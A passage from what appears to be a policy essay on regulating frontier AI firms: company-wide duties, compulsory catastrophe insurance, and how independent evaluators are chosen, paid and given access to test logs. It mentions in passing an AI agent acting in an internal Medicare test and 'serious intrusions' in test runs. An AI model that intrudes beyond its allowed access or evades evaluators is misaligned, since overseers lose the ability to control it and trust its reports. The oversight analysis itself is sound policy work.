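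Many laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, probably fell below the threshold in SB 1047, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but developers might then avoid testing for them. Regulating the company rather than the model avoids this problem because the company's duties apply whatever its tests find.

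Company-wide duties would also cover risks that have little to do with a public release. The Medicare agent, for example, worked in an internal test. A firm can also endanger the public by failing to guard its training techniques or check its employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on new abilities and precautions, extra reports before major decisions, and perhaps a chief risk officer who answers to the board. They do not commit to particular duties, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection nuclear plants receive.

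A company might divide its research among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion limit, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few frontier firms the split would be obvious. The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the limit is harder to answer. The limit would also miss small contractors. Irregular, whose faulty test setup affected four large firms, would be far below it. To cover such cases, the law would have to make the large firms responsible for their contractors' work.

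### Compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers, demand better precautions and charge careless firms more. But existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the harms that matter most for public security.

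Insurance can also make a firm less careful. If an insurer in the earlier investment example covers $2 billion of the owner's $5 billion loss for a fixed premium, the owner stands to lose only $3 billion. It then cuts security spending from $161 million to $110 million and accepts a 3.3 percent risk instead of 2 percent. The public gains nothing from the insurance until the insurer reverses this effect through inspections, policy conditions and premiums that depend on the firm's precautions.

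Trout thinks a weak insurance requirement would achieve little. If it applied to many companies, required only about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers could wait for claims before learning what the risks were. Large firms would insure themselves through subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. He prefers a requirement only for the few leading developers, with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and a ban on using such subsidiaries.

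Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the cover each year for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and that few would offer much more than $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. Anthropic could afford that, but it would need to find insurers willing to sell that much cover. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

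Trout's best precedent is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. But nuclear insurers have decades of experience that AI insurers would almost entirely lack. Trout also acknowledges that insurers have more difficulty with intentional crime. Theft of a model by a foreign state would be such a crime, committed by a capable opponent. A mutual insurer would have access to the developers' own experts, but the developers would then own the company that inspects them.

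Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. If the contractor defence or the state secrets privilege defeats a claim, the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to demand safer military work. Congress could solve this by making developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault. Trout thinks this would also make insurers more effective.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

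An embedded evaluator works inside a firm and can watch decisions and tests as they happen, whereas an auditor usually checks the firm's records against a standard at set intervals. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators from outside. But because these promises are voluntary, the firm invites the evaluator and can decide what the evaluator sees, as OpenAI did when it limited METR and Redwood to one week.

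Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. METR has a policy of taking no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs the firms' cooperation to do its work. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an evaluator that loses access to one of them can no longer evaluate a large share of frontier models.

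*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests what might help. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and their factories reduced pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of random assignment alone is unknown, and AI is harder to measure than factory emissions.

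The same arrangement could work for frontier AI. Developers would pay a compulsory fee, and a public body would hire the evaluators, assign them and decide what they examined. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but employs the resident inspectors at each nuclear plant itself. It moves them to other plants after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff.

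Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute carry out independent assessments. That would take the choice of assessor away from the firms, but the institute belongs to the government department responsible for promoting industry. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people with the skills to test these models. For the next few years, many of these people will probably come from the firms. Barring assessors from working for a developer soon before or after assessing it would protect their independence but shrink an already small pool of candidates.

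Evaluators could check a random sample of test runs instead of reading them all. If one run in a million involved a serious intrusion, a random sample of three million would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such run. OpenAI's review covers billions of runs. A public team could choose the sample, so that the firm no longer decided which week outsiders could see. The team could require the firm to do most of the searching on its own computers, provided the team could check that the logs were complete and the search worked.

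Classified work needs a different evaluator, because the agency using the AI controls both the evidence and the security clearances. If the Pentagon chose and paid the people who checked its use of AI, it would have the same conflict of interest as a firm that hires its own auditor. Congress could assign the evaluation to its own auditors at the Government Accountability Office, some of whom already have clearances. They could examine the full contracts and a sample of the logs in secret. Without describing the operations, they could then publish how often models failed or agencies broke usage restrictions.
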